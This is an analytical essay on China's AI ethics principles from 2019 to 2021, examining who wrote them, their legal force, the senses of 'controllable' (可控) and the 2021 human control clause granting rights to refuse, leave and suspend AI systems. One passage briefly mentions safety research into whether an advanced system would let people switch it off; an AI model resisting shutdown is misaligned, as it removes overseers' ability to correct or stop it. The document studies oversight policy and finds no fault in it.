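# Human control and human primacy in China's AI ethics principles, 2019–2021

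## The three documents, their authors and their legal status

Two Chinese bodies published three sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) between 2019 and 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the Beijing AI Principles (the Beijing Principles) in May 2019. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (the Governance Committee), a government committee linked to China's Ministry of Science and Technology, published the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (the Governance Principles) in June 2019. It published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the Ethical Norms) in September 2021.

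Much of the three documents covers common topics in AI ethics, such as privacy, bias and the fair sharing of benefits. All three also call for AI systems that are controllable (可控), a Chinese policy word for something that people can keep within set limits. The Ethical Norms go further and require that humans keep the power to decide, bear final responsibility for what AI does, and always have AI under their control. These provisions may express a fear that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems, which Chinese writers call 失控 (loss of control). Or they may be about more familiar aims, namely making products reliable, letting users decline a service, preventing companies from shifting blame onto an algorithm, and letting the state steer a new technology. To judge between these readings, one needs to know who wrote the documents and with what authority.

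### The 2017 plan and its timetable

The Governance Committee's two documents derive from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) of the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council's notice (2017), document number 35 of that year, instructed provincial governments and ministries to carry out the plan. It was issued on 8 July 2017 and published on 20 July. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, produced the usual English version, *Full Translation* (2017).

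The plan is primarily an industrial strategy. It has three steps, with targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030. Goals for ethics and law are listed at or near the end of each step. By 2020 China was to have initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025 it was to have a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and be able to assess and control AI security. By 2030 that system was to be more comprehensive. In a passage that otherwise gives the market the leading role, the State Council lists formulating ethical regulations among the government's tasks.

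The planners wanted such norms because they expected AI to change the structure of employment, disturb legal and social theories, violate personal privacy and strain international relations. They asked for prevention and guidance so that AI would develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 analysis by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, adds that the plan calls for an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration and codes of conduct for people who design and develop AI products.

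The Ministry of Science and Technology held a kick-off meeting for the plan on 15 November 2017. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates two bodies to that meeting. One was a Promotion Office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. The other was a committee of 27 people, mostly academics, who were to advise the government on AI projects. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who later chaired the Governance Committee, was one of the 27.

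### The Beijing Principles

The first of the three texts came from outside this system. Its Chinese title, 人工智能北京共识, means "Beijing Consensus on AI". According to the release note in the English full text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter and BAAI led the release. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the Institute of Automation and the Institute of Computing Technology) and an industry alliance endorsed the text on the day it appeared. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), by the state news agency Xinhua, lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members and calls Zeng the director of BAAI. MERICS describes him more narrowly as head of BAAI's centre for AI ethics and governance.

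Of the 15 principles, seven concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Each has a short name ("Do Good", "Control Risks", "Informed-consent") followed by one to three sentences of explanation. The research principles mostly cover what developers should build and consider, the use principles cover the competence and consent of the people AI affects, and the governance principles cover employment, international cooperation and the revision of rules. The last principle, on long-term planning, is the only passage in the three documents that names artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The preamble calls the principles an "initiative", a proposal that others may take up.

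The principles were released on 25 May 2019, the date given in the English full text. Xinhua reported on Sunday 26 May that the institutes had unveiled them the day before. BAAI's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint in a German data-protection journal, gives 28 May, as does TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. The later date perhaps comes from the spread of the news in English. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) is marked as updated on 28 May, though its text dates the event to 25 May.

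MERICS describes BAAI as a leading AI institute backed by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. In 2019 TechNode judged it very likely that the ministry had approved the principles before publication, but this was an inference from the funding, with no document to support it. TechNode also reported that the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the text, which therefore lacks the leadership's full authority. It noted that publishing in English opened the principles to foreign researchers, and Zeng told Xinhua that he and his colleagues wanted a dialogue with international society.

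### The Governance Committee and its eight principles

The Governance Committee is closer to the state, though its members are not officials. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles, from the Washington think tank that then housed DigiChina, names seven members:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University, chairman
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
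- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi, of the facial-recognition company Megvii

The Governance Committee consisted of five academics and two company executives, with no ministry represented. It is linked to government by its origin and its task. According to the committee's release of the *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Promotion Office of the 2017 plan created the committee. New America names the Ministry of Science and Technology as the founder. The two accounts are compatible, since the ministry had convened the meeting where the office was set up, and Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, reports that the committee works under the ministry's auspices.

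Sources disagree on the month in which the Governance Committee was founded. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019, while New America, relying on Xue Lan, gives March. The committee's own release gives no date. The Promotion Office could have made the decision at its yearly work conference on 15 February 2019, but CSET's account of that conference does not mention a new committee. Perhaps the office decided in February and the members began work in March. The evidence supports only early 2019, but on either date the committee existed before BAAI released the Beijing Principles.

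The committee published its text on 17 June 2019 under the title 新一代人工智能治理原则——发展负责任的人工智能, "Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence: Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Drafting it was the committee's main job for the year. The committee says it collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and sought opinions from many sides. New America mentions a report that Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist from outside the committee, sent written recommendations for the first meeting.

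The document has a short preamble and eight principles of one paragraph each: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Under the preamble, "相关各方", the various parties connected with AI development, *should* (应) observe the principles. The English version that the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) republished has "all stakeholders" for 相关各方, which is a fair translation. The sixth principle, on responsibility, names developers, users and recipients of AI. The seventh, on cooperation, adds government departments, companies, universities and the public.

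The Governance Principles have a different standing from BAAI's text. An institute's initiative commits only the institutions that sign it. The Governance Principles come from a body that the state set up to carry out a State Council plan, and they are addressed to everyone in the field, whether or not anyone has signed. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019) reported that Li Meng, the vice-minister of science and technology, spoke about them at BAAI's own conference on 31 October 2019. He named the committee and its principles among the ministry's steps to carry out the 2017 plan, and said that they showed China's basic attitude towards developing responsible AI. In 2021 MERICS still called the Governance Principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics.

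The two drafting groups were nevertheless closely connected. Zeng Yi led the drafting of one text and sat on the committee that wrote the other. Two more of the committee's seven members, Xue Lan and Huang Tiejun, came from universities that had endorsed the Beijing Principles. In May 2019, the month BAAI released those principles, the minister, Wang Zhigang, said the committee was drafting its own, which it published 23 days after BAAI's. The drafts probably influenced each other, although nobody has published a drafting history that shows which phrases passed between them. Similar wording on human control is therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it looks, because some of the same people were involved in both texts. Any difference on this question deserves attention, since Zeng, at least, knew both texts well.

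BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of Zeng's appointments, dates his membership from 2019, and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, still listed it in April 2025.

### The Ethical Norms

The Governance Committee issued its second text, 新一代人工智能伦理规范, on 25 September 2021, and the ministry posted it on its website the next day. According to the opening sentence, the norms are to implement the 2017 plan and to refine the Governance Principles and put them into practice. That sentence does not mention the Beijing Principles. The norms came a year after the first step in the State Council's timetable and well before its 2025 deadline for a system of laws and norms.

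The ministry's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), describes a process of special-topic research, concentrated drafting and consultation. It lists privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as public concerns that the drafters considered. The list ends with "等" ("and so on"), so it does not exclude others, but it does not mention loss of control. Article 1 of the norms has a similar list of problems to avoid, with leaks of information added.

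The text has 25 articles in six chapters, which makes it look much more like a Chinese regulation than its two predecessors do. Chapter one contains the general provisions, including the six basic norms of Article 3: enhancing human well-being, promoting fairness and justice, protecting privacy and security, ensuring controllability and trustworthiness, strengthening responsibility, and improving ethical literacy. The fourth norm ends with the human control clause. The next four chapters contain 18 specific norms, sorted by activity: five on management (Articles 5 to 9), four on research and development (10 to 13), four on supply (14 to 17) and five on use (18 to 22). The last chapter, Articles 23 to 25, covers implementation.

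Article 2 applies the norms to natural persons, legal persons and other institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. Use includes buying and operating AI, so the norms cover ordinary consumers. Management includes strategic planning, writing and enforcing policies, laws and technical standards, allocating resources, and supervision. Most of that is government work, and under Article 7 those who do it should define the limits of their power and not abuse it. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, labels the document as applying primarily to the private sector. That label fits the chapters on development and supply, but the second chapter is addressed largely to officials.

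### The Joint Pledge

On 31 May 2019, six days after the Beijing Principles, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a fourth text, a draft "joint pledge" (公约) on self-discipline in the industry (here the Joint Pledge). A group of institutions led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, founded the alliance in October 2017. The pledge is therefore linked to a different ministry from the one behind the Governance Committee. According to New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft, the alliance had more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. New America calls it pseudo-official.

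The draft has 18 articles in four chapters: general provisions, principles, activities and supplementary provisions. Unlike the other three texts, it is written in the first person. Companies, universities and industry bodies that research, design, make or run AI "make the following commitments". Two commitments directly concern human control. Article 1 opposes letting AI weaken or replace humanity's position. Article 5 calls for humans to be able to take over a system promptly, and explicitly mentions the "loss of system control".

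The alliance took comments until 30 June 2019, and it is unclear whether a final version followed. New America could not tell at the time whether all the members would sign one. Two years later MERICS counted the pledge among China's three seminal sets of AI principles and described it as an industry commitment to self-regulation. This suggests that the pledge had gained some standing, but does not show whether the members ever adopted it. It is safest to read the text as a proposal to the industry that records what people in the field were prepared to write in 2019.

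### What force the texts have

None of the four documents is a law. In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue departmental rules. An expert committee has no such power of its own, and neither does a research institute or an industry alliance. The Beijing Principles and the Governance Principles have no provisions on when they take effect or who interprets them.

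Under Article 23 of the Ethical Norms, the Governance Committee issues the norms, interprets them and guides their implementation. Under Article 24, government departments at all levels, companies, universities, research institutes and associations *may* (可) draw up more specific norms on this basis. Under Article 25, the norms apply from the day of publication, and the committee is to revise them as the economy, society and AI develop. AGORA labels the text "proposed" and "not yet enacted", which is misleading because the norms are not the kind of text that a legislature enacts. No further step was pending in September 2021, and by their own terms the norms have applied since then.

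CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation with a short introduction, notes that the text does not specify how the norms are to be enforced and mentions no punishment for violating them. The Chinese text confirms this, though its language is often strict. Article 14 forbids the infringement of intellectual property by any means, and Article 20 strictly forbids (严禁) the use of AI to endanger national security or public safety. Other laws would penalize these acts even without the norms. Where no other law supports an article, no inspector checks compliance and no court has been told to apply it. This was the status of the human control clause in 2021.

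Such texts can still have effects, since Chinese companies have good reason to take notice of what a ministry's committee publishes. Xue Lan told Dou in June 2020 that more AI companies had released internal management policies based on the Governance Principles. He named none in the published interview, he was judging his own committee's work, and he also urged companies to collect less user data and protect it better. MERICS examines only one company, Megvii, whose executive Yin Qi sat on the Governance Committee. Megvii had its own AI principles and an ethics committee to oversee them, but a foreign expert whom it listed as a member of the ethics committee said that he had never joined.

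## What the documents mean by controllable AI

None of the three documents defines controllability. Each lists it with other technical qualities, and those lists are the best guide to its intended meaning. BAAI's Beijing Principles has its list under the principle "Control Risks". The Governance Committee's two lists are in principle V of the Governance Principles, under the heading 安全可控, which can mean "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable", and in Article 12 of the Ethical Norms.

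### The three lists

Under the "Control Risks" principle in *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, developers should keep improving an AI system's maturity, robustness (the ability to work properly under unusual conditions), reliability and controllability, to protect the data, the system itself and its surroundings. The principle's name suggests that risk is what developers control. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, a blogger's notes on the Chinese original, greentfrapp (2019) found no significant difference from the English apart from some mistranslations. This is one reader's opinion, but it gives some reason to trust the English wording.

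BAAI put the qualities that help outsiders inspect a system under a separate principle, "Be Ethical". These qualities include transparency, explainability, predictability, traceability (people can reconstruct how a result came about) and auditability (an inspector can examine the system and its records).

The Governance Committee combined the two groups of qualities in principle V in June 2019. Under this principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and should become auditable, open to supervision, traceable and trustworthy. The principle also calls for greater robustness and resistance to interference (抗干扰性), and for the ability to assess and manage AI safety. The Committee expanded the list from ten qualities to fourteen in Article 12 of the Ethical Norms.

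| Quality | Beijing Principles (May 2019) | Governance Principles, principle V (June 2019) | Ethical Norms, Article 12 (September 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability (可控性) | "Control Risks" | yes | yes |
| Reliability (可靠性) | "Control Risks" | yes | yes |
| Robustness (鲁棒性) | "Control Risks" | yes | no |
| Maturity | "Control Risks" | no | no |
| Transparency (透明性) | "Be Ethical" | yes | yes |
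| Explainability (可解释性) | "Be Ethical" | yes | yes |
| Auditability (可审核) | "Be Ethical" | yes | yes |
| Traceability (可追溯) | "Be Ethical" | yes | yes |
| Trustworthiness (可信赖) | "Be Ethical" | yes | yes |
| Predictability (可预测) | "Be Ethical" | no | yes |
| Openness to supervision (可监督) | no | yes | yes |
| Resistance to interference (抗干扰) | no | yes | yes |
| Understandability (可理解性) | no | no | yes |
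| Verifiability (可验证) | no | no | yes |
| Resilience (韧性) | no | no | yes |
| Self-adaptation (自适应性) | no | no | yes |

The table omits fairness and accountability, which BAAI also placed under "Be Ethical" and which the committee covers in other provisions.

Robustness (鲁棒) was the only quality that the committee dropped between 2019 and 2021, replacing it with resilience (韧性). The change may be only in wording, since 鲁棒 imitates the sound of the English "robust" while 韧性 is an ordinary Chinese word for toughness. It could also widen the requirement, because a robust system keeps working under strain, while a resilient one recovers after it has failed. The committee's announcement does not make clear which was intended.

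Verifiability and predictability matter more for control. To verify a system is to check that it meets its specification, and people can keep a machine within limits more easily if they can foresee what it will do. Self-adaptation can make control harder, because a system that adjusts itself to new conditions may cope better with them but may also behave in ways its developers never tested. The committee listed this quality without conditions, between resilience and resistance to interference. This suggests that it worried mainly about systems breaking down under stress, since it would probably have attached a condition if its main fear had been losing control of AI.

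Principle V ends with the ability to assess and manage (管控) AI safety, an ability that belongs to organisations rather than software. Article 12 omits it. The term 管控 appears instead in Article 8, which is addressed to those who manage AI, and refers there to "ethical risks". Article 12 also drops 可控 (controllable) from its heading, which is "enhance safety and transparency" (增强安全透明). The committee moved that term to the heading of the fourth basic norm in Article 3.

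### "Continuously improve" and "gradually achieve"

These passages ask for improvement over time. Under principle V, systems should "continuously improve" (不断提升) their controllability and "gradually achieve" (逐步实现) auditability and the three qualities listed with it. BAAI likewise calls for "continuous efforts". In Article 12, the committee dropped "continuously" and kept "gradually". None of the documents sets a level that a system must reach or a date for reaching it. A company whose system is hard to control can therefore comply by making the next version somewhat better, and neither principle V nor Article 12 prohibits it from releasing the present one. The committee wrote stricter rules elsewhere. Article 15, for example, forbids companies to sell AI products that fall short of quality standards.

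In principle V, the committee treated controllability as a matter of degree. In the Chinese text, transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability all end in 性, which works like the English "-ity", and they follow the verb "improve". "Auditable", "open to supervision", "traceable" and "trustworthy" follow "achieve", as states that a system eventually reaches.

English readers may get a different impression of how strict the principle is. The English version that the Chinese Academy of Sciences republished states that AI safety "should be ensured", while the Chinese phrase is 高度关注, "pay close attention to". It also omits "gradually" and describes systems as becoming "easier to audit and monitor". New America's version is closer to the Chinese in both places.

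The drafters may have chosen mild verbs because engineers could not yet promise more. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, a 2020 survey in the journal *Engineering*, covers both the 2019 principles and Chinese projects to develop "governance technologies". Much of the research it cites is about inputs that trick neural networks into errors, such as objects that fool the laser sensors of self-driving cars. Other papers cover mathematical proofs that a network's output stays within set bounds. Nearly all of this work dates from 2017 to 2019. A requirement that systems be verifiable or immune to interference would have excluded most of the neural networks then in use.

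Elsewhere the committee used a much stronger verb, 确保 ("ensure"). In the preamble to the Governance Principles, the aim is to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and the 2021 human control clause begins with the same verb. In both places, control has a different meaning from the one in the lists.

### Three senses of 可控

Chinese officials and engineers use 可控 in at least three ways. They are easiest to tell apart by who holds the control and what it guards against.

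In the engineering sense, control guards against malfunction. A controllable system works as designed, and its operators can keep it within set limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a companion text by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published on the same website as the Beijing Principles, uses the word in this sense. Like the Beijing Principles, it has a principle called "Control risks", under which AI products for children should meet higher standards of maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability. This makes sense only if controllability is a measure of product quality, and a regulator or manufacturer can set a higher standard for some customers than for others.

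In the strategic sense, control means that a country or buyer controls a technology itself and does not depend on the supplier. The set phrases 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") and 自主可控 ("autonomously controllable", often translated as "indigenous and controllable") express this. Rhodium Group's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016) traces the first through Chinese bank regulation. In September 2014 the banking regulator told banks to make 75 per cent of their technology "secure and controllable" by 2019, raising the share by at least 15 per cent a year. A product qualified if it met the industry's information security needs and if its "technical risks, outsourcing risks, and supply chain risks" were controllable.

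The annex to these guidelines showed what this meant in practice. Depending on the product, suppliers might need to have Chinese intellectual property, use domestic encryption or file their source code with the regulator. Officials acknowledged informally that they expected local manufacture, local storage of source code and local research. After protests from Japan, Europe and the United States, China suspended the guidelines in spring 2015 and promised in June to withdraw them and consult on a new draft. The wording nevertheless appeared in the National Security Law of July 2015, which refers to "indigenous and controllable" technologies in Article 24 and the "secure and controllable" standard in Article 25. The law firm Hunton noted that draft rules on security reviews of network products would also have tested whether products were "secure and controllable", and that the meaning of the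 term remained open.

The standards bodies then supplied a definition. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, circulated drafts for processors, operating systems and office software, on which foreign companies commented through the European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016). The final series has the title 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标, indicators for evaluating whether IT products are secure and controllable. The general part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), took effect on 1 April 2019, eleven weeks before the Governance Principles appeared. Its purpose is to protect three rights of the user:

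- **Data control:** the supplier may not obtain the user's data without authorisation.
- **Product control:** the supplier may not operate or manipulate the user's product over the network without authorisation.
- **Product selection:** the supplier may not exploit the user's dependence, for example by forcing updates, withholding technical support or cutting off supply.

Evaluators score a product on its development and production, its supply chain and its maintenance. Some indicators can bring the whole score to zero. In the standard's example, a processor scores zero if a court has found that it infringes intellectual property and the maker has not resolved the matter. A processor can therefore fail as "uncontrollable" even if it does what its user tells it to do. The "user" in the standard is often an institution such as a bank, and the threat to that user's control comes from another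 company.

In the command sense, control means that people direct, overrule or stop a machine, which guards against it acting without them. TC260's 2025 framework on AI safety is a clear example. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the framework called for a human control system at critical stages of AI systems, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

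Saying that a system has good controllability describes the system, while saying that humans decide assigns authority. These engineering and command senses overlap, because an operator who wants to stop a machine needs one that responds to the stop button. But a system can be controllable in one sense and not the other. A delivery company's routing software may be fully controllable for the engineers who run it and leave the drivers no say, and a user may have the right to switch off a system whose off switch does not work.

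### Which sense fits which passage

"Control Risks" uses "controllability" in the engineering sense. It lists the term with maturity, robustness and reliability, and the dangers it addresses are to data, systems and their surroundings. Article 12 of the Ethical Norms uses the term in the same way, and makes developers responsible for controllability because it is in the chapter on research and development.

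Principle V is harder to place because its heading, 安全可控, is the same phrase used in the procurement standard, and a Chinese IT manager would have recognised it in June 2019. But the text below the heading does not mention domestic suppliers, source code or security of supply, and in principle VII the committee encourages cooperation across borders. The qualities listed are about engineering. Only the closing phrase, on the ability to assess and manage AI safety, also implies institutions that supervise the technology from outside. The committee probably borrowed the familiar phrase without the procurement rules that went with it.

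The preamble has a different origin. On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Communist Party, chaired a Politburo study session on AI. According to Xinhua's summary of his speech, translated by New America, he called for work to analyse and prevent AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security, and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The State Council had used similar words in its 2017 plan, but Xi's speech gave them the authority of the party leader. The committee's preamble repeats the three adjectives in the same order (安全可靠可控), though the release introducing the text orders them differently (安全可控可靠).

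Xi's formula is about AI as a whole, while the committee's lists are about AI systems. He spoke of national security just before the formula, and of new laws and research on legal, ethical and social issues just after it. Earlier in the speech he wanted China's core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". A broad form of the strategic sense fits best here, in which the state directs the development of a powerful technology and limits its side effects. Xi also listed "autonomous operation" among the new features of AI, which could support the command sense, but he presented it as one of several signs of rapid progress and did not connect it with control.

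When Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, he kept technological independence separate from the safety formula. In Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) describes the chips and basic software that China should build. The older formula appears in a separate passage about laws, risk monitoring and emergency response. Since one speech uses 可控 in both ways, there is good reason not to assume the procurement meaning wherever the word appears.

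Only the fourth basic norm of the Ethical Norms, in Article 3, clearly uses 可控 ("controllable") to mean that humans have authority over AI. CSET translates the norm's heading as "Assurance of Controllability and Trustworthiness", and its text is about what people may decide. In Article 12 of the same document, the committee used the word in an engineering sense. Article 17, under which suppliers should monitor their systems and be ready to help the parties concerned intervene in them in accordance with the law, falls between the two meanings.

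### One word for safety and security

The other half of the phrase 安全可控 is ambiguous too. 安全 means both safety (protection from accidents and harmful side effects) and security (protection from attack). A translator into English usually has to choose one, even though the Chinese drafter did not have to.

CSET's translator of a white paper on AI standards by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2019) judged "security" more suitable than "safety" in most places and used it wherever the choice was debatable, according to a note in the translation. Xi's 2018 formula therefore appears in the white paper's preface as "security, reliability, and control". In CSET's translation of Xi's 2025 speech, the formula became "safety, reliability, and controllability", although the same editor worked on both translations. The difference comes from the translation, but someone reading only the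 English could conclude that Xi had moved from worrying about attackers to worrying about accidents.

The choice directly affects principle V. The heading in the Academy's English version, "Safety and Controllability", suggests to many readers the research field of AI safety, including the fear of machines that people cannot stop. "Secure and controllable", the usual English for the procurement phrase, suggests a trade dispute. New America's "Secure/safe and controllable" is awkward but allows both readings. Further down, New America translates 抗干扰性 as "tamper-resistance", which implies that someone is tampering. The Academy's "anti-interference performance" is clumsier but more accurate, since interference can be a deliberate attack or ordinary sensor noise.

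Some translations are misleading. The committee makes 社会安全 a precondition of AI development. New America translates the term as "societal security", but the Academy's version uses "social security", which English speakers associate with pensions.

BAAI's English text distinguishes safety from security more carefully. It uses "security" for the data, which can be stolen; "safety" for the environment, where a faulty machine can injure people; and both for the AI system, which can fail or be attacked. This distinction supports the engineering reading of "Control Risks" because it shows what each kind of protection is for.

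In Chinese rules for AI, 安全 can also mean that a system produces politically acceptable text, a meaning that neither "safety" nor "security" conveys. TC260 issued a standard for chatbots and similar services in 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) finds that the Chinese standards in this field reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The 2019 principles came before these standards and do not mention political content, so it would be wrong to read this meaning back into principle V. But the later usage shows that a Chinese commitment to AI 安全, taken alone, is weak evidence of worry about machines escaping control.

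### What committee members said in June 2019

Members of the Governance Committee and staff of the Ministry of Science and Technology presented the Governance Principles to the press on the day of publication. None of the members quoted in the two English-language reports explained what 可控 meant, but their remarks show which problems they had in mind.

In *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), the chairman, Xue Lan, mentioned to China Daily data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety and risks, and the misuse of AI to spread false information through deepfakes, videos in which AI makes people appear to say or do things they never did. Zeng Yi also spoke about deepfakes, and added that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work. "AI safety and risks" could cover loss of control, but Xue's example,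 deepfakes, involves people misusing a tool that works.

Speaking to Liu of CGTN, Xue mostly tried to rebut the idea that lax regulation explained the fast growth of China's AI industry. Zeng contrasted the "human-centric" approach of many companies with a Chinese preference for harmony between humans and ecology. This emphasis was surprising if the committee wanted above all to keep humans in command, though Zeng was describing the principles as a whole, not the fifth one.

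Of the comments that the two outlets printed, only Li Renhan's was about whether people can control AI. "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think," he told China Daily, adding that regulation should "steer it in the right direction and leave room for exploration and growth". His remark shows that the committee knew some people thought AI might be uncontrollable. Li thought they exaggerated and meant to reassure them, and his answer was about how regulators should guide the technology. This is control in the strategic sense, close to how Xi had used the word eight months earlier. One member's comment to a newspaper cannot establish what all seven meant, and China Daily may have translated it from Chinese.

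## Human decision-making power in the 2021 Ethical Norms

In Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms, the Governance Committee used 可控 (controllable) for the authority that people hold over AI. In a single sentence under the heading 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"), it promised humans "full autonomous decision-making power" and the rights to refuse AI services, to leave an interaction with AI at any time, and to halt an AI system at any time. The sentence ends with the human control clause, which requires AI to always stay under human control.

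### The sentence in Chinese and English

Only the Chinese text is authoritative, but foreign readers mostly know the article through English versions. CSET made one translation. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, introduces another in *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*, and AGORA hosts a full copy of that translation. Shen's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* paraphrased the article for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

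| Chinese, with its literal sense | CSET | Zeng Yi's institute | Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 充分自主决策权 (full power to decide for oneself) | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | "full power for decision-making" | "full decision-making power" |
| 选择是否接受…服务 (choose whether to accept services) | "accept or reject AI-provided services" | "choose whether to accept the services provided by AI" | "choose whether to accept AI services" |
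| 随时退出…交互 (leave the interaction at any time) | "withdraw from AI interactions at any time" | "withdraw from the interaction with AI at any time" | "exit an interaction with an AI system" |
| 随时中止…运行 (suspend operation at any time) | "terminate AI system operations at any time" | "suspend the operation of AI systems at any time" | "discontinue its operation at any time" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) | "always under human control" | "always under meaningful human control" | "always under the control of humans" |

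The opening phrase sounds stronger in CSET's English than in Chinese. 充分 means "full" or "ample", and the committee used it ten times, mostly as a stock intensifier in phrases such as "fully respect" and "fully consider". "Fully autonomous" is also confusing because English writers on AI usually apply it to machines that act without people, whereas 自主 here describes humans deciding for themselves. Zeng's institute and Shen both dropped 自主. This loses a possible meaning, since an app that steers its users' choices could leave them formally in charge without letting them decide for themselves.

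Translators also had to choose between "rights" and "power". The character 权 can stand for 权利, a right that someone claims from others, or 权力, a power that someone exercises over them. The committee used both full words in Article 7, on the limits of officials' power and the rights of the people they deal with, but only the shared character in 决策权 (decision-making power). The Chinese therefore supports either CSET's "rights", which makes the phrase look like a guarantee for customers, or "power", which makes it look like a statement about who is in charge.

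The rights differ greatly in how many people they affect. Someone who declines a chatbot, or closes it halfway through a conversation, affects no one else, but someone who halts the system stops it for everybody who relies on it. The committee nevertheless listed the rights to refuse, leave and halt together, as if the same people held them all in the same way.

The human control clause follows the list of rights after a comma and opens with 确保 ("ensure"), a verb that Chinese officials often use at the end of a list to state its purpose. Shen accordingly called human control the goal. CSET made the clause a separate sentence, and therefore a separate requirement. If the clause states a purpose, AI is under human control once people can refuse it, leave it and halt it. If it is a separate requirement, someone must also control AI as a whole, which individual users cannot do by logging out,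 however many of them do so. Shen's reading is at least as natural in Chinese as CSET's, so the clause alone is weak evidence that the committee had AI as a whole in mind.

### "Terminate" and "meaningful"

The English translations by CSET and Zeng's institute differ on what people may do to a running system. The committee wrote 中止, which means "suspend". CSET's "terminate" is the usual English for 终止, a different word with the same pronunciation (*zhōngzhǐ*).

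Chinese lawyers distinguish 中止 (suspension) from 终止 (termination). If force majeure prevents a creditor from suing during the last six months of a limitation period, the period is suspended (中止), and the creditor has six months left once the obstacle is gone. A contract that reaches 终止 has ended. Under Article 21 of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a contractor whose contract has ended (终止) must return or delete the personal data and may not keep any of it.

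The right in Article 3(4) is therefore a right to pause. It suits cases where a system misbehaves and its owner wants to inspect, repair and restart it. AI safety researchers have long studied a different problem, whether an advanced system would let people switch it off for good. Readers of CSET's English translation, which uses "terminate", could easily conclude that the committee was addressing that problem.

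The difference between suspending and terminating an AI system is smaller in practice than in the dictionary. The norms let people suspend a system's operation (运行), and a technician who terminates a running program can usually start it again. Someone who may suspend a system at any time can also keep it suspended. The committee did not specify who may restart a suspended system, or on what conditions, which would matter a great deal if one person stopped a system because it was dangerous and another wanted it back online.

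The institute's English version adds "meaningful" to the committee's phrase 人类控制, "human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats have used it since about 2013 to exclude nominal control, such as that of an operator who approves each target without the time or information to judge it. The added word therefore sets a standard for the quality of control. A clerk who approves a thousand machine decisions an hour could count as a human in control under the Chinese wording, but probably not under the institute's English.

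Zeng sat on the Governance Committee, so his institute's English version may reflect how one of the drafters understood the clause. The institute may also have chosen a phrase that foreign readers already knew. Either way, only the Chinese text has the committee's authority, so the qualification should not be attributed to the committee as a whole.

### Which humans hold the rights

Article 3(4) gives these rights to 人类, which means humankind, or human beings as opposed to other kinds of being. This is an odd word for a customer, because individuals are the ones who log out of a chatbot. A consumer rule would give the rights to the user (用户), a word the committee used in Articles 15, 16 and 17. The committee also wrote about the individual (个人) in its norm on privacy, and about the parties concerned (相关主体) elsewhere.

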